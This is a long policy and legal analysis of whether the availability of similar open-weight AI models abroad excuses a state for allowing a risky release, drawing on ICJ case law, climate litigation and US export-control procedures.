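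The condition could be very hard to meet for open weights. If the rival has published a dangerous model's weights, anyone can remove that model's refusals. OpenAI could still offer a hosted model with somewhat looser filters and be more protective than the rival. But if OpenAI published equally capable weights, users could remove the refusals from those too, so it would need a safeguard that is harder to remove than the rival's.

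The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice also uses comparison, but differently. A developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular systemic risk. The reference model must have passed the full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code came out. The developer must know enough about its design, capabilities and safeguards to make the comparison, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risk is unacceptable. The new model must not score higher on relevant benchmarks, beyond a negligible margin, create a materially different way for the harm to happen, or differ from the reference model in any known way that is likely to increase the risk. A developer that meets these conditions does not need, for example, independent outside evaluators for that risk.

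The EU provision saves work when there is good reason to think a similar model is safe, whereas OpenAI's clause applies when a similar model is unsafe. A competitor's reckless release therefore does not help a developer under the EU text, because a model with unacceptable risk cannot serve as the reference. An older hosted model would also be a poor reference for open weights, even with identical scores, because releasing the weights removes the developer's control over use, which can increase the risk.

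Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to scale precautions according to how a model compares with the best closed models. They write that a model adds minimal risk if it offers only capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, but concede that most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with such baselines.

Their scale moves whenever the frontier does. An open-weight model that scored 165 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index would have matched the best closed models in April. By October it would have been six points behind the leaders and might have qualified for lighter checks without having changed. DeepSeek's policy is similar, because its standard procedure applies to any model weaker than the strongest open-weight model already published. Lighter checks would be justified if defenders had improved as much as the frontier, but neither scale measures that directly.

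### The case for asking what a release adds

A government that looks only at absolute risk may restrict something for no benefit. For example, if an encyclopedia explains how a virus spreads just as well as a model does, banning the model for that reason would take it away from legitimate users without hindering attackers.

Assessing marginal risk also helps show where prevention can work. Kapoor and colleagues note that mail filters and operating system warnings already catch many phishing attacks, whether a person or a model wrote the emails. If filters prevent most of the harm, improving them may protect people better than restricting another text generator. The method does not always favour release, either. It identified open image models as a serious problem when many people were more worried about biology.

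Comparing a new model with existing ones also reduces the need to estimate how many people would try to misuse it and how many would succeed, which nobody can do with much confidence. If the new model is no better than existing open-weight models at any step of an attack, and no easier or cheaper to use, its marginal risk is near zero regardless of the number of attackers.

The conditions about ease and cost matter because two models can have the same score while one lets an attacker afford attacks on a much larger scale. In AISI's tests, on tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28 at advertised prices. With $1,000, an attacker could pay for 80 tasks with Claude or about 3,500 with DeepSeek. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they looked only at test scores, and that ease of fine-tuning or a tendency to invent facts could make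 one model more dangerous than another.

Kapoor and colleagues do not offer their method as a complete basis for release decisions. It covers only known dangers and cannot weigh the added benefits of openness against the added risk. A developer who reports a low marginal risk has therefore answered an important question, but a government would still need to ask others.

### The objection from cumulative risk

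The main objection is that many small increases in risk can add up to a large one, as in the example of the eight releases. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes marginal risk as one way to evaluate open releases, but warns that increases that look acceptable individually can compound into a substantial rise in total risk. Tse and colleagues give the same warning and advise developers to review periodically whether the release threshold should change.

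Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI conducted the study that supported the release of gpt-oss. They gave more weight to the model's marginal risk over existing models than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do so little about open weights once they are released. But they also wrote that developers should consider absolute risk, warning that a series of open-weight releases could otherwise "progressively push the frontier to high or critical levels" without any one release making a clear jump.

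Defenders of marginal risk can reply that withholding the latest model does not undo earlier releases. If total risk is already too high and the new model adds nothing, withholding it sacrifices its benefits and prevents no harm. This reply holds only when the model adds nothing, because withholding a model that adds 10% would prevent that 10%. The cumulative objection is therefore strongest against small but real additions.

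Current tests often cannot distinguish a small increase in risk from none. On biology tests, for example, Wallace and colleagues could conclude only that the modified gpt-oss scored within the noise of the best existing open-weight models or marginally above them. A developer could therefore honestly report "no significant difference" from the previous model eight times in a row while the risk doubled.

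Testers could detect such a drift by comparing every new release with both an old reference model and the latest competitor. A gap too small to see between neighbouring releases should be visible between the first and the eighth. A government could then set two limits, one on how much a single release adds and another on how far the total has risen since a fixed date. The second limit would stop the total from doubling unnoticed, but it would be harder on later developers, because the fifth company in the example would be refused for a percentage increase no larger than the first company's.

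## Whether similar models abroad excuse a state

If someone uses a published model in an attack abroad, the developer's government may reply that the attacker could have got the same help from another country's model. No court has ruled on this argument in a case about AI. The argument combines four claims, each a challenge to a different part of the case, so a government can be right about one and still lose.

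| The state's claim | What it has to assume | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| The release created no significant risk | The duty covers only significant risks; only the risk this release adds counts; similar models already give attackers the same help | Whether there was a duty to prevent this release's effects |
| More care would have achieved nothing | The state owes only reasonable measures; a measure that prevents no harm is not reasonable; attackers would have used another model whatever the state did | Whether the state breached its duty |
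| The release did not cause the harm | Compensation requires a causal link; there is no link if the harm would have happened anyway; this attacker would have managed with another model | Whether the state must pay |
| Other states do the same | Other states allow similar releases; what they allow sets the standard | How much care the state owed |

A government that has tested both its own model and a similar foreign one may be able to prove that its release added no significant risk. This excuses the release only if added risk is all that counts, which is doubtful. Foster (2025), in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, notes that under the climate opinion even "activity that is insignificant in isolation" can trigger the duty of prevention, because the damage comes from the sum of such activities. A government therefore cannot escape the duty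 by dividing a large danger into small releases. But a second model may give attackers nothing new, whereas every tonne of greenhouse gas adds to the total.

Even if similar models abroad would have made a ban pointless, a state has no excuse for skipping measures that work regardless of what others publish. For example, a warning about the kinds of flaw a model can find helps software makers defend themselves against foreign models too. Governments that say more care would have achieved nothing are usually thinking of a ban. Their argument also doesn't excuse a failure to test, because officials need tests to know that the domestic and foreign models are alike.

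Other states' conduct can help to show what is reasonable, but if careless states counted as much as careful ones, a common breach would become the standard. The commentary in the International Law Commission's *State responsibility* (2001), which covers the general rules on when a state answers for breaking international law, begins from the principle that each state is responsible for its own wrongful conduct. Without that principle, states that committed the same breach could each use the others' conduct as an excuse.

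### What the Court decided about Serbia

The *Bosnian Genocide* case offers the closest judicial answer to the claim that more care would have achieved nothing. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys at Srebrenica. The International Court of Justice (2007) held that this was genocide, but that the killings were not attributable to Serbia and that Bosnia had not proved Serbian complicity. The Court separately considered whether Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to prevent genocide.

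The authorities in Belgrade had strong political, military and financial links with the Bosnian Serbs. On 14 July the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, pressed President Slobodan Milošević to arrange access for the Red Cross and the UN refugee agency. The authorities claimed they had been powerless. The Court thought this hard to reconcile with their known influence, and found they had not shown that they tried to use it.

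The duty to prevent genocide is an obligation of conduct, so a state is responsible if it manifestly fails to take measures within its power that "might have contributed" to preventing genocide. How much a state must do depends on how much it can influence the people involved. That influence varies with the state's distance from the events, its ties to those people and the limits international law places on its actions.

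The Court said it was therefore irrelevant whether a state claimed, or even proved, that all the means reasonably at its disposal would not have been enough. Such a claim is usually hard to prove, and it has no bearing on whether the state tried. The Court added that several states, each complying with its duty, might together have achieved what one state could not. It found, by twelve votes to three, that Serbia had violated the duty to prevent genocide.

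When the Court turned to compensation, however, it said that the question it had just set aside became "directly relevant". Bosnia could receive compensation for the deaths only if the Court could conclude with sufficient certainty that Serbia would have averted the genocide by acting lawfully. The evidence did not show this. By thirteen votes to two, the Court decided against ordering payment and treated its declaration of the breach as sufficient satisfaction, a form of reparation that acknowledges the wrong without money.

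Under this approach, a government could be found in breach over a model release and still pay nothing. The judgment also leaves a state one possible defence against a finding of breach, because the duty covers only measures that might have helped prevent the harm. A state cannot excuse itself by arguing that a measure would not have been enough by itself, but it does not have to take a measure that could not have helped even if every other state had done its part.

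### From genocide to the no-harm rule

The Court expressly confined its 2007 analysis to the Genocide Convention, so it doesn't automatically apply to AI. The argument for extending it is that its reasoning rests on the nature of an obligation of conduct, not on anything specific to genocide. The Court has since described the duty to prevent environmental harm in the same terms. The point about combined efforts also fits climate change, which no state can stop alone.

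A better reason for doubt is that withholding a model's weights deprives researchers and clinics of something useful. A state gives up little by trying to stop a genocide, even if the attempt will probably fail, because nobody has a legitimate interest in letting the genocide continue. Under a standard of reasonable care, a government may compare the loss from withholding weights with the protection it expects to gain.

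The difference in control favours the complainant. Serbia had influence over a foreign army, whereas a state of origin with suitable laws can order a company on its own territory not to publish. The Court did not accept Serbia's claim that it was powerless, so a government that could have stopped a release with such an order has less reason to expect the Court to excuse it.

It seems right to extend the central proposition to the no-harm rule, so that a state cannot answer a charge of carelessness by saying only that its own care would have been insufficient. This applies most clearly to easy precautions such as testing and warning other governments. Whether it was reasonable to demand an outright ban should depend partly on the chance that the ban would have helped. A small chance could be enough to justify banning a model that might cause an epidemic, but not one that writes slightly better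 scam emails.

### Can there be a breach before anyone is hurt?

Another part of the 2007 judgment helps a government whose developer has published a model recklessly but without any known misuse. The International Court of Justice said that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. It relied on Article 14(3) of the Commission's articles on state responsibility, under which a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event happens. A state that does nothing to prevent the event therefore commits no breach if the event never happens.

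This seems to conflict with the climate opinion that the United Nations published in August 2025, in which the Court said that a wrongful act makes a state responsible "whether the act causes harm or not".

The two statements may be compatible, though. The climate opinion describes the general law of responsibility, which does not add a requirement of damage. A particular duty may still include that requirement, as the duty to prevent genocide does. The Court had no pressing need to say whether the no-harm rule includes it, because it had already found significant harm to the climate. Both sides can quote the opinion, since shortly before the broad statement the Court described the wrongful conduct as "actions or omissions causing significant harm to the climate system".

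A complaint that the state skipped a required assessment avoids much of this dispute. Costa Rica breached its duty to assess the environmental impact of its road even though Nicaragua did not prove significant harm. By analogy, a state could be in breach on the day it lets a developer publish a dangerous model without tests. It is less certain that allowing the release, apart from the missing tests, would be a breach before any injury. The argument that it would be is that the state's careless conduct is complete at publication.

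Even if a breach requires harm, it does not follow that the state's carelessness must have caused the harm. Serbia could breach its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurred, but Bosnia did not have to prove that Serbia could have stopped it.

### When two causes are each enough

The claim that the release did not cause the harm usually relies on the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have happened without it. If a guard leaves a gate unlocked and a thief walks in, the guard's lapse caused the theft if a locked gate would have kept the thief out. The Court applied essentially this test to Serbia when it considered compensation.

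The test fails when each of two causes is sufficient on its own, which philosophers call overdetermination. Suppose two people separately light fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it. The house would still have burned without the first fire, and also without the second, so the test implies that neither fire caused the loss. Yet each person would have had to pay for the damage if theirs had been the only fire.

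An attack with an open-weight model may have a slightly different structure, in which the attacker uses one model while an equivalent one remains unused. This is called pre-emption, where one cause produces the harm and a backup would have produced it otherwise. The but-for test does not count the model the attacker used as a cause, just as it would not count a poisoner's act as the cause of a death if someone else had prepared a second poisoned cup.

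Richard Wright, an American legal scholar who built on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed a better test in 1985. A factor is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. Each fire passes because, together with the dry weather and the wooden walls, it was enough to destroy the house, and the weather and walls alone were not. A model also passes if the attacker used it to do something beyond their own abilities, because it was a necessary part of a set that includes the attacker's plan and the victim's unpatched computer. The unused model fails because it played no part in the attack.

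The International Court of Justice has not adopted Wright's test by name. Even under that test, a claimant would have to show that proper regulation would have kept this model from the attacker, because the claim is against a government for poor regulation. The claimant would also have to identify the model the attacker used, which may be impossible if the attacker ran it on a private machine.

### Several states, one injury

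Article 47 of the Commission's articles applies when several states are responsible for the same wrongful act. An injured state may invoke the responsibility of each, but may not recover more in total than it lost. A state that pays may be able to seek a contribution from the others. The article would apply to two governments that jointly ran a laboratory and published its model. If each government instead let its own company publish a model, there would be two wrongful acts and Article 47 would not strictly apply.

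According to the commentary in *State responsibility*, when several states separately contribute to the same damage, such as by polluting one river, a tribunal judges each state by its own conduct and obligations. In *Corfu Channel*, Yugoslavia appears to have laid the mines, but the Court still awarded Britain the full amount of its claim against Albania for failing to warn the ships. The Commission found that practice and case law did not support reducing reparation when another cause contributed to the damage, unless the victim was partly at fault. A state can still avoid paying for a part of the injury that clearly had a separate cause.

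A responsible state may have to pay for all of the damage if nobody can determine how much each party caused. In the *Zafiro* claim, which Britain brought against the United States, a ship's Chinese crew had caused some of the damage and Filipino insurgents had apparently caused some too. The tribunal could not tell how much each group had done. It held the United States liable for the whole amount, but refused to add interest because others had caused a considerable part of the damage.

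These authorities give only limited help to a victim of an AI-assisted attack, because they concern harms to which every cause made a difference. A warning from Albania would probably have saved the British ships, and each discharge into a river makes the water dirtier. The rule that a second cause does not reduce compensation leaves open what happens when either cause alone would have been enough.

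The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities* judgment (2022), on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for unlawful conduct during a war there, comes closer to that problem. Congo argued that Uganda had to pay for all damage that would not have occurred but for its breaches. Uganda answered that this was not enough to prove a direct and certain cause. The dispute was therefore over whether the but-for test was sufficient, while the AI problem is whether it is always necessary.

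The Court treated the district of Ituri differently from other parts of the country because Uganda had occupied it. As the occupying power, Uganda had a duty of vigilance over armed groups there, including rebels acting on their own account. The Court reversed the usual burden of proof for injuries in Ituri, so Uganda had to pay unless it showed that a particular injury did not result from its failure as an occupying power. *Separate opinion of Judge Yusuf* objects that this required Uganda to prove "a double negative fact". Uganda had relied on the *Bosnian Genocide* reasoning to argue that the damage would have happened anyway, but the Court rejected the comparison because the earlier case had not concerned an occupation.

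Outside Ituri, Uganda owed nothing for the acts of rebel groups that it neither controlled nor had a duty to watch. Congo also claimed 45% of all the war damage, roughly the share of its territory under Ugandan influence, but the Court found no basis for that figure in law or fact. But it said that a state is not freed from paying just because the damage also had other causes. Kisangani, for example, had suffered from fighting between Ugandan and Rwandan forces. In such situations, the Court said, one actor may sometimes have to make full reparation, while in other cases a court should divide responsibility among several.

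A government complaining about a model would want to invoke the Ituri rule, which would make the state of origin prove that another model would have served the attacker equally well. This is unlikely to succeed because the Court reversed the burden of proof on the basis of occupation and effective control, and a state that regulates a software company does not control the people who download the company's product.

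The complainant could find more support in the Court's brief remark, in the same judgment, that the causal link required may vary with the rule broken and the nature of the injury. The duty to take care before a release is meant to guard against misuse by others. If the existence of another tool always broke the causal link, breaching that duty would seldom lead to compensation, especially in a field where similar models appear every few months. The Court has not decided this point, which is an inference from its remark.

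### Causation in the climate opinion

In the climate proceedings, some participants said that nobody could prove causation because so many sources contribute to warming. Others wanted the Court to presume it. In its opinion, the Court accepted neither position and kept its usual test of a sufficiently direct and certain causal link, which it considered flexible enough for climate change.

Under the Court's two-step inquiry, a claimant first shows that climate change produced a given event or trend, such as more frequent floods, and then how far a particular state or group of states is responsible for the resulting damage. Science can often help with the first step, but the second depends on the facts of each claim. The Court also said an injured state may invoke the responsibility of each wrongdoing state separately. By analogy, a government could not demand that a victim also sue every other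 country that had published a similar model.

For an AI-assisted attack, the claimant would similarly ask whether a model's help made the attack possible, then whose model it was and whether the state had been careless in allowing its release. Investigators might establish that the attackers needed a model's help from what they achieved and how quickly. Establishing whose model it was would often be harder than attributing emissions in a climate case, because scientists can estimate each country's emissions, but there is no comparable record of what people do with downloaded weights.

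The analogy with emissions is also imperfect in a way that favours the state. Emissions accumulate, so a country's share of the total is some guide to its share of the damage. Model releases do not accumulate in this way if they are perfect substitutes. A state that published five of ten equivalent models has not necessarily caused half of the attacks, because the first model alone might have made all of them possible.

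### Two states that cite each other's models

Suppose the two companies in the earlier example are in State A and State B. Their models are equivalent, and the expected number of attacks rises from three a year to eight whether one or both companies publish. Nothing similar is public yet. Both governments allow publication on the same day, and State C suffers an attack. State A says the attacker could have used B's model, and State B says the same about A's.

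Each statement is true. But if both states may rely on their statements, neither has done anything wrong, even though together they have added five expected attacks a year. The argument is circular because each release is harmless only if the other goes ahead, and the other is justified only in the same way.

The *Bosnian Genocide* reasoning fits this case well. If both states had complied, the five additional attacks would not be expected. A court deciding whether A was in breach should therefore ask what A and B could have achieved together by taking care, at least while B could still comply.

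State A may object that if B is certain to publish, holding back harms A's own clinics and companies and protects nobody. This is a fair point if B's decision is fixed, but A cannot assume that it is. A could propose to B that both postpone release, or announce that it will wait for as long as B does. If A made no such offer, it neglected an easy measure that might have contributed to prevention.

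State C would still have trouble getting compensation. If the attacker used A's model, A could argue under a strict but-for test that B's model would have worked too. That argument could defeat C's claim, even though C could have recovered from A if B had not also breached its duty. A rule under which a second breach cancels liability for the first is hard to defend. A tribunal could avoid that result by treating the two breaches as concurrent causes, then making A pay in full or dividing the loss. The 2022 judgment gives some support to either solution, but the 2007 judgment suggests that C would receive no compensation.

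The excuse that similar models exist abroad is weakest for the state that allows publication first. Suppose State A allows publication in January and State B in June. In January no comparable model is public, so A is relying on a prediction that one will be. Even if the prediction comes true, A has exposed other countries to five additional months of risk and may have encouraged B to hurry. Whether A's decision caused an attack would depend on the date of the attack. An attacker in March could not have used B's model, but one in August could have used it instead of A's.

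State B has a much better argument in June, because A's weights are already public. Even if every government complied perfectly from then on, attackers would still have A's model, so the point about combined efforts no longer counts against B. If B's model would not make attacks easier, cheaper or more effective, B is right to claim that it adds no significant risk. B would have to support that claim by testing both models after modification, and small differences would still count towards cumulative risk. The claim would also be weaker if B had helped bring about A's release, for example by announcing in December that it would publish whatever A did.

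The United States could make an argument like B's for Amazon's Ergo, which trails the already public Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability, though general scores do not establish how the two compare in biology. China would have more difficulty citing one Chinese model to excuse another, since it could have stopped both. Even if the later release added no risk, the complaint would then apply to the earlier one.

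The case for excusing a state is strongest when the release is an exact copy of a file that is irrevocably public. If a website in State D hosts A's weights unchanged and hundreds of other sites do too, removing that copy protects nobody. The case for excusing State D would be weaker if the website offered a version with the refusals removed, or one compressed to run on a phone, because such a version could help someone who lacked the skill or equipment to use the original.

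### Necessity and another state's breach

A government might accept that the release would otherwise breach its duty, but argue that necessity justifies it. Article 25 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), which reproduces the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, allows this defence only narrowly. Breaking the rule must be the only way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The breach must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the duty is owed, or of the international community as a whole. A state that contributed to the situation cannot use the defence.

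Losing customers to foreign developers would hardly qualify as necessity. In the 1997 *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case, Hungary cited environmental dangers to justify suspending and abandoning work on a Danube dam project. The International Court of Justice rejected the plea because the dangers were too uncertain and not imminent, and Hungary had other ways to deal with them. Fears about falling behind in AI are usually at least as speculative.

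The plea could be stronger in an emergency. Suppose attackers were using State B's published model to disable hospitals in many countries, and only State A had a model that hospitals could run offline to defend themselves. State A would still have to consider a gated download for hospitals and security agencies before publishing the weights to everyone. Even if the plea succeeded, Article 27 leaves open whether State A would have to compensate countries that its release harmed.

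State A could not justify its own release as retaliation for B's either. International law allows countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that an injured state takes to make a wrongdoer comply. Under Article 49, the injured state may direct them only against the wrongdoer and must, as far as possible, choose measures that let it resume its own duty later. Publishing a second model would not undo the first release, could not be reversed, and would endanger countries that had broken no rule.

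B's own release could matter if B claimed compensation. Article 39 takes account of an injured state's wilful or negligent contribution to its own injury, so A might owe B less if the attackers had used both models. It could also reduce the award for a hospital that had negligently ignored a security update. But A could not use B's conduct under Article 39 to reduce what it owed State C, which had published nothing.

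## The same argument in fossil fuel cases, export controls and arms transfers

Coal companies, machinery exporters and arms manufacturers have long argued that if they don't supply a customer, a competitor will. Most judges in climate cases have not been persuaded, though a Dutch court recently accepted the argument for an oil company's sales. American export officials have a formal procedure for accepting it, while arms-exporting states consult each other before they sell to try to prevent one state from making a sale that another has refused. These examples show what has persuaded judges and officials, but they don't bind any state's decisions on open weights.

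### Small shares of a large harm

In *Urgenda* (2019), the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order that the Netherlands cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government had objected that Dutch emissions were a tiny part of the world total. The court replied that each country is responsible for its own part, since otherwise any country could escape responsibility by pointing to its small share or to other countries' failures. It added that no reduction is negligible, because the world can emit only a limited amount more before warming becomes dangerous, and every reduction leaves more of that amount unused.

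The European Court of Human Rights rejected a similar "drop in the ocean" argument in *KlimaSeniorinnen* (2024), which an association of older Swiss women brought against Switzerland. It found a violation of the right to private and family life, partly because Switzerland had not quantified a national limit on its emissions. The court required only that reasonable measures could have had a real prospect of changing the outcome or reducing the harm, not proof that the harm would have been avoided if the state had acted. The International Court of Justice applied a similar test to Serbia.

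A German court reasoned similarly about a company. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer, sued the energy company RWE for about $20,000 towards flood defences, in proportion to its 0.38% share of global industrial emissions. The court dismissed the claim in 2025 because the flood risk to his property was below the legal threshold. But according to *Corporate defences in climate litigation* (Walker-Crawford, Reyes and colleagues, 2026), a study of ten cases against companies, the court held that a small share of emissions does not in principle rule out liability.

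American officials and judges have been more receptive to this argument. In September 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed to withdraw the findings behind its climate rules for power plants. One of its reasons was that ending all emissions from the American power sector would have a negligible effect, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The same year, Maryland's highest court affirmed the dismissal of climate suits against energy companies. Justice Gould wrote in a concurrence that no single sale of fuel "creates a foreseeable risk of harm to any identifiable person", as quoted in Jones Day's *Maryland Supreme Court Affirms Dismissal of State Climate Change Suits* (2026).

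The first published model that can guide a novice through growing a dangerous pathogen creates a foreseeable risk by itself, so Gould's reasoning does not suit it. The *Urgenda* reasoning does not suit the tenth such model, which may add no danger if it is exactly equivalent to the other nine.

The human rights rulings also have a territorial limit. On the day it decided *KlimaSeniorinnen*, the European Court refused to hear claims that young people in Portugal brought against 32 other states, because the claimants were outside those states' jurisdiction. A patient harmed by a model that a company published in another country would probably face the same obstacle. The patient's government would have to rely on the no-harm rule and could cite these cases only for their reasoning.

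### Coal that someone else would mine

Fossil fuel producers make a stronger claim than small emitters do. They say that if they leave coal or oil in the ground, competitors will sell the same amount and total emissions will not fall at all. Lawyers call this market substitution.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. BLM* (2017), a federal appeals court reviewed the US Bureau of Land Management's decision to issue four leases in Wyoming covering about two billion tons of coal. The Bureau had concluded that national emissions would be much the same whether or not it issued the leases, because power stations would otherwise buy the coal elsewhere. The court called this irrational, because removing that much coal from the market would tend to raise its price, and some power companies would then switch to other fuels. The Bureau had no evidence to the contrary. The court ordered it to redo the analysis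 but left the leases in place, so the ruling limits how an agency may assess substitution but does not forbid it to approve a mine.

That distinction matters less in international law than it might seem, because assessment is part of the duty there too. *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions* (Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke, 2025) reprints an analysis of the opinions by the International Court of Justice, the law of the sea tribunal and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. According to the analysis, all three treat impact assessment as part of a heightened standard of diligence. A state that simply assumed substitution would have skipped part of the assessment.

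In *Gloucester Resources* (2019), a New South Wales court went further. It refused permission for an open-cut coal mine whose owner had argued that investors would otherwise open mines in other countries. The judge, Brian Preston, found no proof that they would, and also held that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable because a hypothetical project elsewhere might cause the same one. The second point is more useful to a critic of open weights, since it would apply even if a foreign release were fairly plausible. But Preston also objected to the mine's effects on the landscape and the local community, so the refusal did not depend on climate alone.

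Other courts have accepted the substitution argument. In 2016, Queensland's Court of Appeal let stand a finding that the proposed Alpha mine would not increase global emissions, because power stations would burn other coal instead. In *Milieudefensie v. Shell* (2024), a Dutch appeal court overturned an order that Shell cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. The court agreed that Shell owed a duty of care to limit emissions but, as *The Substitution Effect* (2025) recounts, accepted that reducing Shell's fuel sales would not lower total emissions.

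The court's reasoning was narrower than that summary suggests. Shell sells a lot of fuel that other companies produce, and could have met a percentage target by selling less of it, but another trader would then have sold the same fuel to the same customers. The court distinguished this from investment in new oil and gas fields, which it thought might conflict with a company's duty of care.

A year later, a Swiss court rejected the argument in a case that residents of the Indonesian island of Pari brought against the cement maker Holcim. Holcim had said competitors would take over its emissions. Walker-Crawford and colleagues report that the court thought other companies' emissions made no difference to the merits of the claim. The ruling decided only whether the case could go ahead, and Holcim has appealed.

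The Shell case suggests a distinction between hosting an open-weight model and publishing a new one. A website that hosts an unchanged copy of a public model is much like a trader reselling another company's oil. Publishing a new model is more like opening a field, even if other fields already exist, because nobody else can supply that particular file until its developer releases it. Whether the new model adds to the danger still has to be measured.

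### Why copied weights are closer to perfect substitutes

Substitution can be partial or perfect. Let s be the share of a withheld supply that others would replace, and H the harm that the supply would have caused if nobody replaced any of it. Then:

harm prevented by withholding = (1 − s) × H

If s is 1, substitution is perfect and withholding prevents nothing. For fossil fuels, s is usually lower. In *Finch* (2024), a case about oil wells in Surrey, the UK Supreme Court cited research finding that each barrel of oil one region leaves undeveloped reduces world consumption by 0.2 to 0.6 barrels over the longer term. That puts s between 0.4 and 0.8, so leaving a field of 100 million barrels untouched would reduce consumption by 20 to 60 million barrels.

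The effect depends on price. Other producers can replace the missing oil only by drilling wells that cost more, so the price rises somewhat and people use less. Published weights are different because another copy costs almost nothing and downloads do not reduce the supply. If an equivalent model is already public, withholding a second one makes no attacker pay more or wait longer. The assumption that the American court called irrational for coal may therefore be correct for weights.

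It is correct only if the other model is already public and, after modification, helps attackers just as much and as cheaply. Officials will rarely be certain of all this. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the foreign model is a perfect substitute and a 10% chance that it is no substitute at all. On average, withholding their own model would then prevent a tenth of H, which is still large if H is large enough.

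The comparison with coal is closer when no equivalent model is public yet, because a government that cites a planned foreign release is relying on a forecast, as the mining company did.

### How American exporters prove foreign availability

American export rules allow a company to argue that foreign competitors have made a restriction pointless. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the procedure. According to BIS's *Office of Technology Evaluation*, the procedure aims to reduce the burden of licensing where foreign supply has made a control ineffective. The evidence must meet all four criteria in BIS's *Part 768*, some of which apply to open weights better than others.

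| Criterion | Meaning in the export rules | Applied to a foreign open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The buyer's country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Met once the weights are public, but not by a promise to publish |
| Foreign source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Met on paper, but unpersuasive if the foreign model derives from one that the state itself let out |
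| Sufficient quantity | Enough to make the control ineffective | Met by a single file, because anyone can copy it |
| Comparable quality | Alike in function, performance and whatever else matters to the control's purpose | Needs tests of both models for the dangerous ability |

For most machinery, quantity is a real obstacle to foreign availability. A foreign factory may make an excellent machine but only three a year. Model weights can be copied in any quantity, so foreign availability depends almost entirely on whether the quality is comparable.

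BIS usually wants several kinds of evidence for each criterion, such as manuals, sales receipts, eyewitness accounts and laboratory comparisons. When it assesses availability to friendly countries, it ordinarily excludes items they can get only under licence from a government that cooperates with American controls. By analogy, a foreign model that only vetted organisations can use should not count as available to criminals.

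BIS used this procedure in a 2014 case. SEMI, an association of companies that supply chipmakers, said that China already had its own plasma etching machines, which cut fine patterns into semiconductors. American companies needed a licence to sell similar machines there. BIS consulted other agencies and exporters, then sent people to China, where they visited a manufacturer and a chip factory that used a Chinese machine. BIS found that Chinese machines were good enough and numerous enough to make the control ineffective (Federal Register, 2015).

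BIS drafted a proposal for the State Department to put to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of governments that coordinate controls on arms and sensitive technology. That May, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the machines eligible for a licence exception for civilian customers but did not abolish the control.

Almost seven months passed between SEMI's submission and the published finding. Open-weight models have recently taken four to seven months to match closed models at hacking, so an equally slow inquiry into AI models might compare two that few people still used. Officials could work much faster in this case because they would not need to visit a factory and could download the foreign model and test it the same day.

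If a control no longer works but the government still thinks the export is dangerous, the president may keep the control on national security grounds, but must then actively negotiate with the foreign supplier's government to end the supply. This override lasts six months and can be extended by up to 12 more if the talks are making progress. If they fail, BIS lifts the control.

Another provision addresses cumulative risk. A company that has been refused a licence can ask for approval of that particular sale on grounds of foreign availability. Such approvals must not end a control through a series of sales that together amount to a sufficient quantity. Officials must also refuse any sale that would by itself make the control ineffective. For open weights, the equivalent would be refusing a release that would itself create the availability later developers could rely on.

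The analogy has two serious weaknesses. First, the procedure was meant to decide whether a control still serves American security, not whether an export wrongs a third country, so it is poor evidence that states think availability excuses harm under international law. Second, BIS can review its findings and restore a control if the foreign supply ends, but a government that let a company publish weights after a mistaken finding could not recall them.

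The United States treated encryption software, which people can also copy freely, differently. Part 768 does not require availability reviews for the encryption products that President Clinton moved to the Commerce Department's control list in 1996. Clinton explained in his order that exporting them could harm national security even where comparable foreign products existed, and that a public inquiry into foreign availability might reveal classified information. The United States has therefore not always let availability decide whether to control exports, even for software. The order still concerned American interests, however, and Washington relaxed most of the encryption controls in 2000.

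### The model-weight rule and its withdrawal

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS applied export controls to model weights. The new category, 4E091, covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations. Sending the weights to any other country generally required a licence. According to the National Law Review, BIS would presume approval for a list of allied countries and refusal for the rest. *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* reports that companies headquartered in the United States or certain allied and partner countries could use an exception to export the weights without a licence to any country not under an arms embargo.

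*Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* also explains that the rule did not control open-weight models, or closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one, even if they exceeded the 10^26 threshold. If a better open-weight model appeared anywhere in the world, some closed models would no longer be controlled. This was sensible given the rule's purpose, because stopping a foreign government from buying a closed model achieves little if it can download a better one.

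BIS left closed models built from open ones outside the control unless the extra training used more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the operations used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken 2 × 10^26 operations, for example, the limit would have been 5 × 10^25.

A state defending a release could cite the rule as official recognition that what is already public affects what is worth restricting. But the rule is weak support for the release itself, because open-weight models were exempt only because American export rules do not cover published software and technology. Nobody had to judge whether publishing them was safe. Perversely, an American developer with a model far above the floor needed a licence to send the weights privately to a customer in an arms-embargoed country, but could avoid the control by publishing them, which would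 also have raised the floor for its competitors.

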